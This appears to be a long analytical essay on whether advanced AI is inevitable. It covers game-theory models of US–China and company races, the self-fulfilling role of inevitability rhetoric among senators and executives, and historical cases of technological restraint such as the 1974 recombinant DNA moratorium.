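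Until a technology's effects are known, competition depends on what people expect it to do. AI well short of superintelligence can make money for its developer and strengthen an army, so each new model may be a sensible purchase or investment. The premise that competition forces companies and states to build may therefore hold for every step except the last one, to superintelligence. Nobody can be sure where that step lies because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, current assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A developer that stops at a safe distance gives up some of these advantages, so it has a reason to go closer to superintelligence than it would if it had no competitors.

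This makes the effect of competition harder to judge than in Dafoe's theory. The effect depends on how dangerous the technology is, how much each side fears the other's victory and what each expects the other to do. Game theory is useful because people have to state these assumptions to apply it.

### Two countries and one decision

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with two countries that could each build superintelligence. One country thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first. It puts the chance at 60% if its rival does, because it trusts the rival's precautions less than its own. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. Carlsmith chose these figures to illustrate the argument, not as estimates.

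He does not assign values to the outcomes in which humanity survives, but we can add them. Let extinction be worth 0 to the country, a world it leads be worth 1, and a world its rival leads be worth v. If neither rushes, the outcome is worth (1 + v)/2, halfway between leading and being led by the rival.

Suppose the rival goes slow. If the country rushes, it has a 50% chance of a world worth 1, which makes rushing worth 0.5. If it goes slow too, it has a 90% chance of the shared outcome, which is worth 0.45(1 + v). Rushing pays only if

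0.5 > 0.45(1 + v), which means v < 1/9.

Rushing would be the better choice only if the country thought a world led by its rival would be less than a ninth as good as one it led itself. If it thought the rival's world would be half as good, going slow would be worth 0.675 and rushing 0.5.

Now suppose the rival rushes. If the country rushes too, the simplest assumption is that each is equally likely to finish first, so rushing is worth half of 0.5 plus half of 0.4v, or 0.25 + 0.2v. If the country goes slow, the rival wins, which is worth 0.4v to the country. Rushing is therefore better whenever v is below 1.25, which is true for any country that does not prefer its rival's leadership to its own.

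| The country's choice | Worth if the rival goes slow | Worth if the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Go slow | 0.45(1 + v); 0.675 at v = 0.5 | 0.4v; 0.2 at v = 0.5 |
| Rush | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2v; 0.35 at v = 0.5 |

If the rival sees things the same way from its own side, each believes that its own precautions are better. They cannot both be right, but people act on what they believe. Below 1/9 the game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither rushed. Above 1/9 it is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt that the others will stay. Each side then does best by doing what the other does, so neither has a reason to change course if both are going slowly or both are rushing.

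Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which only an enforceable agreement or something like it would help. A stag hunt is more hopeful, though each country must still trust the other to some extent for both to reach the better outcome. If v is 0.5, going slow is the better bet for a country that thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. The threshold rises to 76% if v is 0.25 and falls to 26% if v is 0.75. Hostility therefore raises the amount of trust a country needs, which does harm well before the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

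The result also depends on how much a slowdown reduces the risk. If going slow together reduced the risk only to 30%, the threshold for v would rise from 1/9 to 3/7. If the risk stayed at 50%, rushing would be the better choice for any country that even slightly preferred to lead. Someone who thinks extra time is useless will therefore see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who trusts safety research will see it as a stag hunt.

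Restraint is also easier to defend if both countries' systems could cause extinction. The calculations above assume that when both countries rush, only the winner's system can do so. But both countries might finish, and Carlsmith points out that their safety efforts might fail separately. If the two risks were entirely independent, humanity's chance of surviving both systems would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If each country were still equally likely to lead afterwards, rushing against a rushing rival would be worth 0.1(1 + v) and going slow would be worth 0.4v. If v was above 1/3, going slow would then be better whatever the rival did. Two countries using similar methods would probably make similar mistakes, so complete independence is an extreme assumption, but some independence seems likely.

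The prize for finishing first is uncertain too. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a rival's nuclear forces. If so, winning is worth less than the table's payoffs imply. They add that a race could itself cause a war, a risk the table leaves out. For instance, it could make governments fear that they were about to be overtaken, or encourage them to automate decisions about nuclear weapons.

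### From arms race to suicide race

Grace had made a similar argument in 2022 with a series of simple games. In her arms race game, each player can spend one unit to build weapons, and a player with more weapons takes everything the other has, which is worth ten units. If only one player builds, that player gains nine and the other loses ten. If both build, each loses one. In any single round, a player does better by building, but escaping the game would be better still.

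In the suicide race, everything is destroyed if anyone builds, so a rival's plans give a player no reason to build, since building could not prevent the disaster. She thinks few people are that pessimistic about AI, so she also considers a game in which building leads to disaster half the time and to the usual arms race the other half. Building alone has an expected value of −1, which is worse than the 0 each player gets if neither builds. If the other player builds, building too has an expected value of −6 and not building has one of −10, so the best choice is again to copy the other player.

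Under her rules, if the chance of disaster is below 45%, building is always better and the game is an arms race. Between 45% and 90% it is a stag hunt, and above 90% neither side should build, whatever the other does. She warns that the payoffs are made up and that the real thresholds will be different. Human extinction, for example, would be a loss far more than ten times the cost of the research.

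For a player who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction, a small change in the assumptions can reverse the best choice. In Grace's game, a 50% chance of disaster is just enough to keep such a player from building against a peaceful opponent. In the example with two countries, a country with this view has a v of 0 and rushes, because a joint slowdown still leaves a 10% risk.

She then built a more complicated model in a spreadsheet. Two players divide their effort between making AI more capable and making it safe, and each benefits from part of the other's safety work. In one case, the opponent puts all its effort into capability, and uncontrolled AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the other player moves from no safety work to only safety work, its chance of winning falls from 50% to zero. It still does best by working only on safety,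 although most people would expect the model to favour racing. Half of that work benefits the opponent, and making the opponent's victory safer is worth more to the player than its own chance of an unsafe victory.

This depends heavily on the opponent using the research. In a conversation Grace recounts, a friend objects that the other side may not. If a rival ignored it, the player would have gained very little by giving up the race. Grace says that her models probably aren't very good and claims only that they show the best speed is not obvious, which is a fair reading. The models are a stronger objection to anyone who is sure that racing is rational than to someone who has compared the risks and decided to race.

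### More rivals and more information

Frontier AI has more than two competitors, and companies can reduce their precautions by degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, which it assumes will be very powerful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, describes a team's capability as how quickly it could develop the technology if it took no precautions. Each team also feels some degree of enmity towards the others. A team can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety precautions, but this encourages its competitors to do the same.

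*Racing to the precipice* looks for Nash equilibria, sets of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. It finds that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The model has three versions, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. More surprisingly, the danger rises as they know more, probably because a team that knows how close its competitors are also knows how much safety it must give up to beat them.

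A newer model suggests that secrecy can be harmful as well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) on two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. If the risk is low, they can race for ever; if it is high, they cannot, as in Grace's games. But hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The two findings may be compatible. In a single contest, a team that knows its rival's strength can judge how far to cut safety, whereas firms that meet repeatedly need to see whether the other has kept to the slower pace. Developers who make an agreement need to be able to verify that everyone is complying, which may not require them to reveal everything they can do.

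There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such contests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Their choices depended on their appetite for risk and also on the opponent's last move, as one would expect in a stag hunt. But those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Someone is behind in almost every race, so copying an opponent's safe choices may not be enough to keep development slow for long. Volunteers in an idealised game are a weak guide to the decisions of governments or large companies, which have advisers and far more to lose.

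Racing may also make the technology more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that hurrying leaves developers less time for safety research at each level of capability, and that fierce competition draws people and computing power away from that research. The risk, set at 50% in the example with two countries, could therefore be higher for a country that rushes against a close competitor than for one that rushes with a comfortable lead. Mutual rushing would then be worse than the table shows.

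### Players who do not believe in the risk

All these arguments for restraint assume that the players take the danger seriously, and some may not. Carlsmith acknowledges that a country or company that thinks the risk is imaginary may rush whatever the others do. It would not want everyone to slow down either, because it would see a slowdown as only delaying the benefits. The game is then neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma, and there may be no agreement that both sides would prefer to a race.

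Even partial disbelief can have this effect. Suppose a leader puts the risk from rushing at 10% and thinks that a joint slowdown would remove it entirely. Against a slow rival, rushing is worth 0.9 and going slow is worth (1 + v)/2, so rushing is better unless v is at least 0.8. Many informed people put the risk at about this level. When Grace was writing, the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. A leader who shared that estimate and distrusted a foreign rival could understand the situation correctly and still decide to race.

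One such player can undo the restraint of others. A country that does believe in the danger, and values its rival's world at 0.5, gets 0.35 by joining the race and 0.2 by staying out, so on the original figures it joins. A country that expects a second rushed project to add substantially to the danger may do better to stay out, but it still lives with the risk its rival creates. The objection therefore doesn't change the arithmetic of the stag hunt, but it makes the result much less reassuring. Two countries can settle on going slow only if both fear the technology enough and each knows that the other does.

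Grace is optimistic about persuasion. She observes that hardly anyone eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people know it is bad for them. If building a certain kind of AI were plainly bad for the builder, spreading good information might be enough to prevent it. She also says she has had little trouble discussing the danger with strangers. But sand is an easy case because the harm is immediate and nobody profits from eating it. With AI, the benefits come first and experts disagree about the harm, so persuasion may work only after a frightening accident or a clear experimental result.

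Sceptical companies are a more manageable problem than sceptical states. A government can require every developer in its territory to meet the same safety standards, so a company no longer has to worry that slowing down will lose it business to domestic competitors. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic overall, but he is more hopeful about coordinating companies because solving such problems is an ordinary function of a state. No equivalent authority exists above states, and he doubts that the world should want one, since it would concentrate a dangerous amount of power. Countries would have to rely on treaties, inspections and pressure from other countries. Competition between American companies is therefore a poor excuse for inaction by the American government, which could change the rules they all face. The argument that restraint is futile depends much more on foreign rivals, usually China.

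### Whether the United States and China are racing

American politicians and executives talk as if there were a race. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, who in August 2026 wanted measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is leading. Rendall and colleagues cite an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues that describes technology companies as power brokers in this supposed race.

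These statements are good evidence of how influential Americans see the situation, but they are weaker evidence of what either government is doing. A commission can recommend a programme that nobody funds. Zuckerberg's company competes with Chinese developers and stands to gain from measures that hold them back. Both countries could also compete hard to sell AI or use it in factories and weapons without either government trying to reach superintelligence first.

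Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Two of the three, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had argued against racing the year before, so the assessment is not neutral. The word "yet" also matters, because a country may hold back either because it sees no reason to race or because it lacks the means, and in the second case it could start as soon as it had them. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason applied. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as the same three researchers say, and each side may reach its own conclusion about who is ahead.

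Even inconclusive evidence can affect what the United States should do. In the two-country example, a government that thinks a world led by its rival would be half as good as one it led itself should go slow if it thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. A government that thinks its rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction should rush even if it knows the rival is going slow. Americans who disagree about racing may therefore agree about China's present intentions but disagree about how bad Chinese leadership would be or how dangerous the technology is. More intelligence about Chinese laboratories would not settle either dispute.

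Grace points out that if, as the usual argument holds, the United States would gladly slow down but cannot because China would press ahead, then China is well placed to propose that both slow down, and it should expect the United States to accept. The same is true with the countries reversed. Each could at least find out whether the other is willing, which would require far less sacrifice than slowing down. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. If China is not yet racing, Americans who insist that it is could draw it into a race.

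## How belief in inevitability can help to bring it about

If Americans drew China into an AI race by insisting that it was already racing, their belief would start out false and become true. The sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of belief a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast about technology can affect the outcome, because people can hear it and act on it.

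The claim that advanced AI is inevitable could come true because people believe it. Investors who expect AI to arrive whatever they do may decide they would rather own part of it. Engineers may join the companies building it for similar reasons, and legislators may stop proposing limits they think would fail. These choices make AI more likely to arrive, and to arrive sooner. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) takes this idea from the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about a technology attract the money, talent and legitimacy that help to fulfil them.

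Suppose a project costs $10 billion, and each of twenty investors would put in $1 billion if they expected at least nine others to do so. If they all expect the others to stay away, nobody pays and they turn out to be right. If they all expect the others to join, the project gets twice the money it needs. The technology and the investors' wealth are the same in both cases. But expectations can decide the outcome only when the project is feasible and people's decisions depend on one another. If one investor could pay for everything, the others' beliefs would hardly matter.

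Spending can also keep a project going after people have stopped believing in it. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) describe research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that this creates a "lock-in" effect, because investments require returns and governments come under pressure to keep their promises.

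### Moore's law

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that coordinated an industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. Chip companies came to treat the forecast as a schedule, though no law of physics required it, and from the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would need. Suppliers could develop machines years before anyone could use them, because they expected their customers to be ready. A chip company that expected its competitors to keep to the schedule was under strong pressure to do the same.

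It is hard to say how much the forecast known as Moore's law contributed to progress in chips. Customers wanted better chips, so companies would have tried to make them anyway. The forecast probably did more to align the timing of their investments. It also could not keep progress easy forever. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites economists who treat the end of Moore's law as one sign that new ideas are becoming harder to find.

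Ray Kurzweil used Moore's law as a template for technological progress in general, and Sam Altman has written of "Moore's Law for everything" and a future that is "unstoppable". Moore's law is an odd model for a process that nobody can stop, since the doubling continued for so long partly because companies organised themselves to keep it going.

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, trace such arguments back to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. In 1983 Vinge declared that a technological singularity was inevitable, meaning a change so rapid that human affairs could not continue as before. Ten years later he added a reason to expect it, which was that superintelligent machines would confer such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini warn that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely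 be because "enough powerful competitors within the AI space have come to believe it is so".

Fisher and Severini's argument is about incentives, and they do not try to measure the effect. The pressure to hurry comes from believing not only that AGI is inevitable but also that it is near and that the winner will benefit. Somebody who thought AGI was certain but a century away would have little reason to hurry, and so would somebody who expected the first builder to lose control of it. Fisher and Severini doubted that anyone could be confident that AGI was near. AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote in January 2025, which makes their doubts less persuasive but strengthens the pressure they describe.

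Belief may also spread because believers do well. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, claims that being "agi pilled", or convinced that AGI is coming, has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades. He adds that organisations end up bringing AGI about faster whatever their original goal. If so, sceptical organisations would lose money and influence even if nobody changed their mind. But roon gives no figures, and believers may have succeeded simply because they were right about the technology.

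### What senators and executives say

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for common assumptions in six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She coded about 15 hours of testimony by theme. Three themes came up often: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies' success with it serves American values.

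William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because companies and researchers had published the algorithms and anyone could send software around the world at the press of a button. That is a good reason to expect existing software to spread, but a weaker one for future frontier models, which also require huge numbers of the chips that Nvidia sells. Leach argues that senators took up the industry's assumptions, and she quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so he cannot have got it from Dally's testimony.

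Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that some experts wanted to pause AI development but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach attributes this to a belief in technological inevitability, but Blumenthal gave a narrower reason. He compared AI to a gold rush in which everybody was trying to get to the gold and there were few law enforcers to prevent crimes. This is a prediction about what companies do without rules, and legislators can make rules. Blumenthal was also predicting the behaviour of an institution he belonged to. When the chairman of the subcommittee responsible for AI says he doesn't expect a pause, other senators have less reason to spend time on a bill that would require one.

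He had access to other opinions, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who testified at the same hearing, had signed an open letter that March calling for a pause of at least six months. Leach gives representative quotations, not counts, so her work shows that people in the hearings treated AI as inevitable, but not how often they did so or whether any senator changed position as a result.

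She also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony that AI is unstoppable yet so fragile that heavy regulation would stall it. The two claims can be consistent if "inevitable" means inevitable somewhere in the world, and the fear is that strict American rules would move development abroad.

Barkett compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Altman's is about 1,000 words long and Amodei's about 10,000, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Each writer distances himself from hype or concedes some risk before making sweeping predictions. Each also presents AGI as the next stage of human progress, mentions dangers without letting them change his conclusion, and implies that companies like his own are indispensable. Altman, for instance, reduces decades of disputed research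 and expensive decisions to the words "deep learning worked", which leaves out that people chose to fund it.

Barkett argues that competitors have good reason to sound different, so the similarities probably reflect the position both companies are in. This is plausible, but two essays are a small sample, and he accepts that imitation or shared market pressures may be part of the explanation.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, used a larger sample and a more systematic method. He identified 19 executives and investors with great influence over AI, then selected 14 texts by the seven who had written most about its effects on society. He labelled individual sentences according to whether they expressed or contradicted an excessive trust in technology, including how they responded to concerns about AI. Each text's score was

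adherence = weighted pro-technology statements − weighted statements against.

He counted statements per 1,000 words and gave double weight to the more central or forceful kinds. For example, if a 2,000-word text had six sentences calling technology the driver of progress, they would add 6 to its score, because that is three per 1,000 words, counted twice.

In ten of the 14 texts he found both a promise of a nearly utopian future and a portrayal of technology as the driver of progress. The second category includes sentences that call technology the essential or primary cause of progress as well as those that call it inevitable, so at most ten of the texts combined utopia with inevitability. The authors also differed a great deal. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, became more critical after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, while five of the seven authors became less critical.

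Both samples include *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the two researchers read it differently. Barkett uses it as a leading example of writing that makes AGI seem inevitable. Pérez-Urbina places it among texts that temper their optimism by challenging the idea that technology inevitably drives progress. Barkett relies partly on a passage in which Amodei writes that humanity was already heading somewhere "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". But Amodei was writing there about democracy and the rule of law, with AI as a way to reach them more quickly. This disagreement suggests that any count of inevitability claims depends heavily on how the researcher interprets each text.

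### Whether the belief changes events

These analyses are good evidence that influential people make the claim, but they do not establish that it changes what anyone does. Barkett says that his method cannot show whether readers are persuaded, and Pérez-Urbina avoids drawing conclusions about effects.

The timing in Pérez-Urbina's data also fits the opposite explanation, that commercial success made executives more confident about the future. They grew more enthusiastic after ChatGPT attracted an enormous number of users, and investors put more than $100 billion into AI in 2024. Confidence and investment probably reinforce each other, but texts alone cannot show how much each contributes.

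An experiment could separate them better. Researchers might tell one randomly chosen group of engineers or legislators that experts think AGI is inevitable, and another that experts think it depends on policy, then compare the jobs or laws each group favors. A survey would be less useful, because people who already oppose regulation may say that AI is inevitable to justify their view. The race experiment with volunteers offers some indirect support for the mechanism, but responding to an opponent's last move is not the same as believing that a technology will arrive anyway.

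Expert forecasts cannot settle the matter either, because the experts may already believe that advanced AI is inevitable. Fisher and Severini make this criticism of the surveys that Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey responded, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the surveys. The results may therefore not be independent evidence, because the respondents may already have been convinced that AGI was coming.

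Despite all this, the belief could still be true. Barkett acknowledges that talk of inevitability helps companies maintain their valuations, and Mechanize's founders argued that automation was certain while the company was recruiting engineers to automate work. Such motives are a reason to check the claim, but chip companies also profited from Moore's law, and their chips did keep improving for decades. The case for AI's inevitability has to depend on independent discovery and competition, regardless of who benefits from making it.

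### Warnings and dissent

People who fear AI can make its arrival sound certain too. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark treat AGI as an unavoidable milestone that could end in catastrophe. Fisher and Severini read Bostrom as saying only that such a future is likely. That reading better fits his cautious wording of the technological completion conjecture.

Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), alongside manifestos by an accelerationist and by critics of AI's present harms. MIRI sounds fatalistic about what would happen if somebody built a misaligned superintelligence, which it expects would wipe out humanity. But it wants countries to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, which would make no sense if the outcome were already fixed. An engineer who says that a bridge will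 collapse under a heavy lorry is not predicting that a lorry will cross it. Even so, a warning that superintelligence could overpower everyone may encourage someone who thinks it can be controlled to try to get it first.

Some people in the industry now openly reject the assumption. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted on X about "a particular form of lazy thinking within the AI industry". He meant the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely, according to the wording reproduced in IANS's *‘Handover of society’ to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving*. The next day he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and that leadership mattered more than ever, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

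Yet Wang's first post also said that "superintelligence is arriving", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's as yet unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's Claude model. The two statements are consistent if he expects superintelligence soon but thinks people can still choose its form. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and he urged the whole industry to leave its "default path".

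Wang's posts are useful evidence that a senior person at a frontier developer can reject inevitability, but weaker evidence that he will act on that view. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician whose response appears in Common Dreams, objected that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should require it to. Wang did point out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg wanted all developers to spend most of their computing power on serving customers instead of on recursive self-improvement. That would suit Meta, which already has an enormous number of customers, so Wang's view may also be convenient. It would carry more weight if he named a limit that Meta would accept even if it put the company at a disadvantage.

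### If we do not, someone else will

Developers sometimes defend their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. In American debates, that someone is usually China. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs the AI safety start-up Neolithic, disputes this premise in Common Dreams, saying that the danger affects everybody and that China is concerned about it too. But even if someone else would do the work, the argument can still fail.

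The force of the argument that someone else would do the work anyway depends on what one thinks makes an action wrong. If an engineer turns down a job and an equally capable person takes it the next day, the refusal has almost no effect on the technology. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences may conclude that accepting the job would have done little harm. Others hold that people are responsible for what they do themselves. On this view, a person who pockets a wallet left on a bench is a thief even if the next passer-by would have taken it.

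Even judged by consequences, the excuse works only if the replacement would be just as fast and no safer, and if the builder does not speed up everyone else. This last condition is hard for a frontier developer to meet. In the earlier example, ten teams each have a 20% chance of a breakthrough every year. If one closes and the others are unaffected, the breakthrough comes about 13 days later on average. But suppose the other nine learned from that team's results and raised money to catch up with it, and would otherwise have had only a 15% chance each. Without that team, the breakthrough would have come about 66 days later on average. Its founders could truthfully say that somebody else would have succeeded, but they would still have brought the breakthrough forward by about two months.

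The figures are invented, but the launch of ChatGPT shows how such an effect can arise. Pérez-Urbina writes that AI development accelerated dramatically afterwards. Other companies could already build similar systems, and OpenAI's success gave them a much stronger reason to do so.

Some developers go further and claim that if they do not build advanced AI, someone less careful will. This could justify taking part, but only if the developer really is more careful than the others and reduces the danger by more than its participation adds. Suppose every existing developer would run a 20% risk of catastrophe and a new one would run only 10%. If the newcomer has a one in four chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17.5%. But if its arrival makes everyone hurry and raises each developer's risk by more than a seventh, the overall risk will be higher than if it had stayed out.

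The writer Ruxandra Teslo, quoted in thezvi, reports a feeling of inevitability and helplessness among people who create AI, some of whom want an outside force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop themselves. Her account is anecdotal, but the feeling makes sense if each expects the others to continue, and it is a reason to support a rule that would bind all of them. A developer that justifies building AI by saying others will build it anyway, and then lobbies against any rule that would stop them, helps make that prediction true.

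## How technologies have been delayed, abandoned or banned

The prediction that nobody could stop AI rests partly on past attempts to stop other technologies. Governments, companies and scientists have delayed or abandoned many technologies that people wanted, but have failed to hold back several others. Researchers who doubt that AI is inevitable have collected cases of restraint, though few of these cases have been studied much.

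### Lists of unbuilt technologies

In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas separates long delays from deliberate abandonment. Many of the delays had nothing to do with caution. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after about five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity earlier. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's Tokugawa rulers, by contrast, chose to ban firearms, and Maas says the ban lasted 250 years.

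The abandoned projects are closer to what advocates of restraint have in mind. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year AI programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, although other people continued to work on AI.

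The reasons for delaying or abandoning a technology vary widely. Nuclear-powered aircraft were too costly and risky. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Rivalries within governments delayed India's nuclear weapons and the first Soviet intercontinental missiles. In other cases officials doubted that the technology would work, objected to it on moral grounds or gave in to public pressure. The cause affects how long restraint is likely to last. A project stopped because of its cost may resume when the price falls, and a rivalry within a government may end when a minister leaves. Moral objections and treaties are better evidence that people can refuse a technology they expect to be useful.

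Grace lists technologies that she guesses would be very valuable but that people have slowed over safety or ethical concerns. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her list also includes fracking, genetically modified food and recreational drugs. She concludes that people commonly slow technologies out of caution, even excessive caution.

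AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, uses a stricter standard. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group searches for cases in which somebody might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. It has investigated only three. According to *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, cooling the planet by geoengineering could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Countries that restrict nuclear power lose $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year. During the covid pandemic, the lack of challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, led to the loss of $1–10 trillion and at least 100,000 lives.

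These figures are very rough. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which summarises the same research, puts the cost of restricting nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries. The essay is more useful on how restraint works. Scientists and campaigners stopped even small geoengineering experiments, and governments now cite the resulting lack of research as a reason not to use the technology. Similarly, after about 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer nuclear plants, so they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

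Restraint of this kind can also end abruptly. The taboo among scientists on geoengineering research depended on the opinions of a few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years, though nobody has yet deployed the technology.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Around 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and to put the result into bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971. An instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed because *E. coli*, the bacterium most laboratories used, also lives in the human gut. He telephoned Berg, who dropped the experiment.

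Two years later, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a much easier way to combine genes, and more biologists began to worry. In July 1974, a committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one involved giving self-copying DNA new genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other joining such DNA to DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses.

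The biologists who paused their gene-cloning work were the ones who most wanted to continue it. The technique could answer questions that had been out of reach, and it could also make money. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how experiments by Berg's students both frightened and excited biologists.

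The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and most agreed that research should resume under strict rules. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the final American guidelines were issued in July 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria, of which only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for the vast majority of the work, could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. Companies followed the rules voluntarily. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) credits the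 European Molecular Biology Organization with a key role in the guidelines in both Europe and North America.

In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for President Clinton's bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan found no known violations of the voluntary moratorium but two known violations of the later guidelines. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for rat genes that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported their claim that they destroyed the material as soon as they realised their mistake. By Cook-Deegan's account, the scientist who cloned the insulin gene had known since a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the carrier was uncertified, but did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March. Some of the facts were still in dispute in a patent case twenty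 years later. The university's announcement in May 1977 did not mention the breach, which was not public until a reporter for *Science* revealed it that September.

The only deliberate violation came in 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department. These cases suggest that scientists mostly obeyed, but that competition tempted some to cut corners and that outsiders could be slow to notice. A secret military laboratory would have been even harder to detect. Cobb (2025) argues in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, would have improved the discussion of that danger if he had been at Asilomar.

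The danger that was discussed turned out to be close to non-existent. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists had since carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Sceptics of restraint can fairly count this as a false alarm, though the precautions required little sacrifice. But Grace (2015) points out in *The Asilomar Conference* that a precaution against an unlikely catastrophe can be sensible even if the catastrophe never comes.

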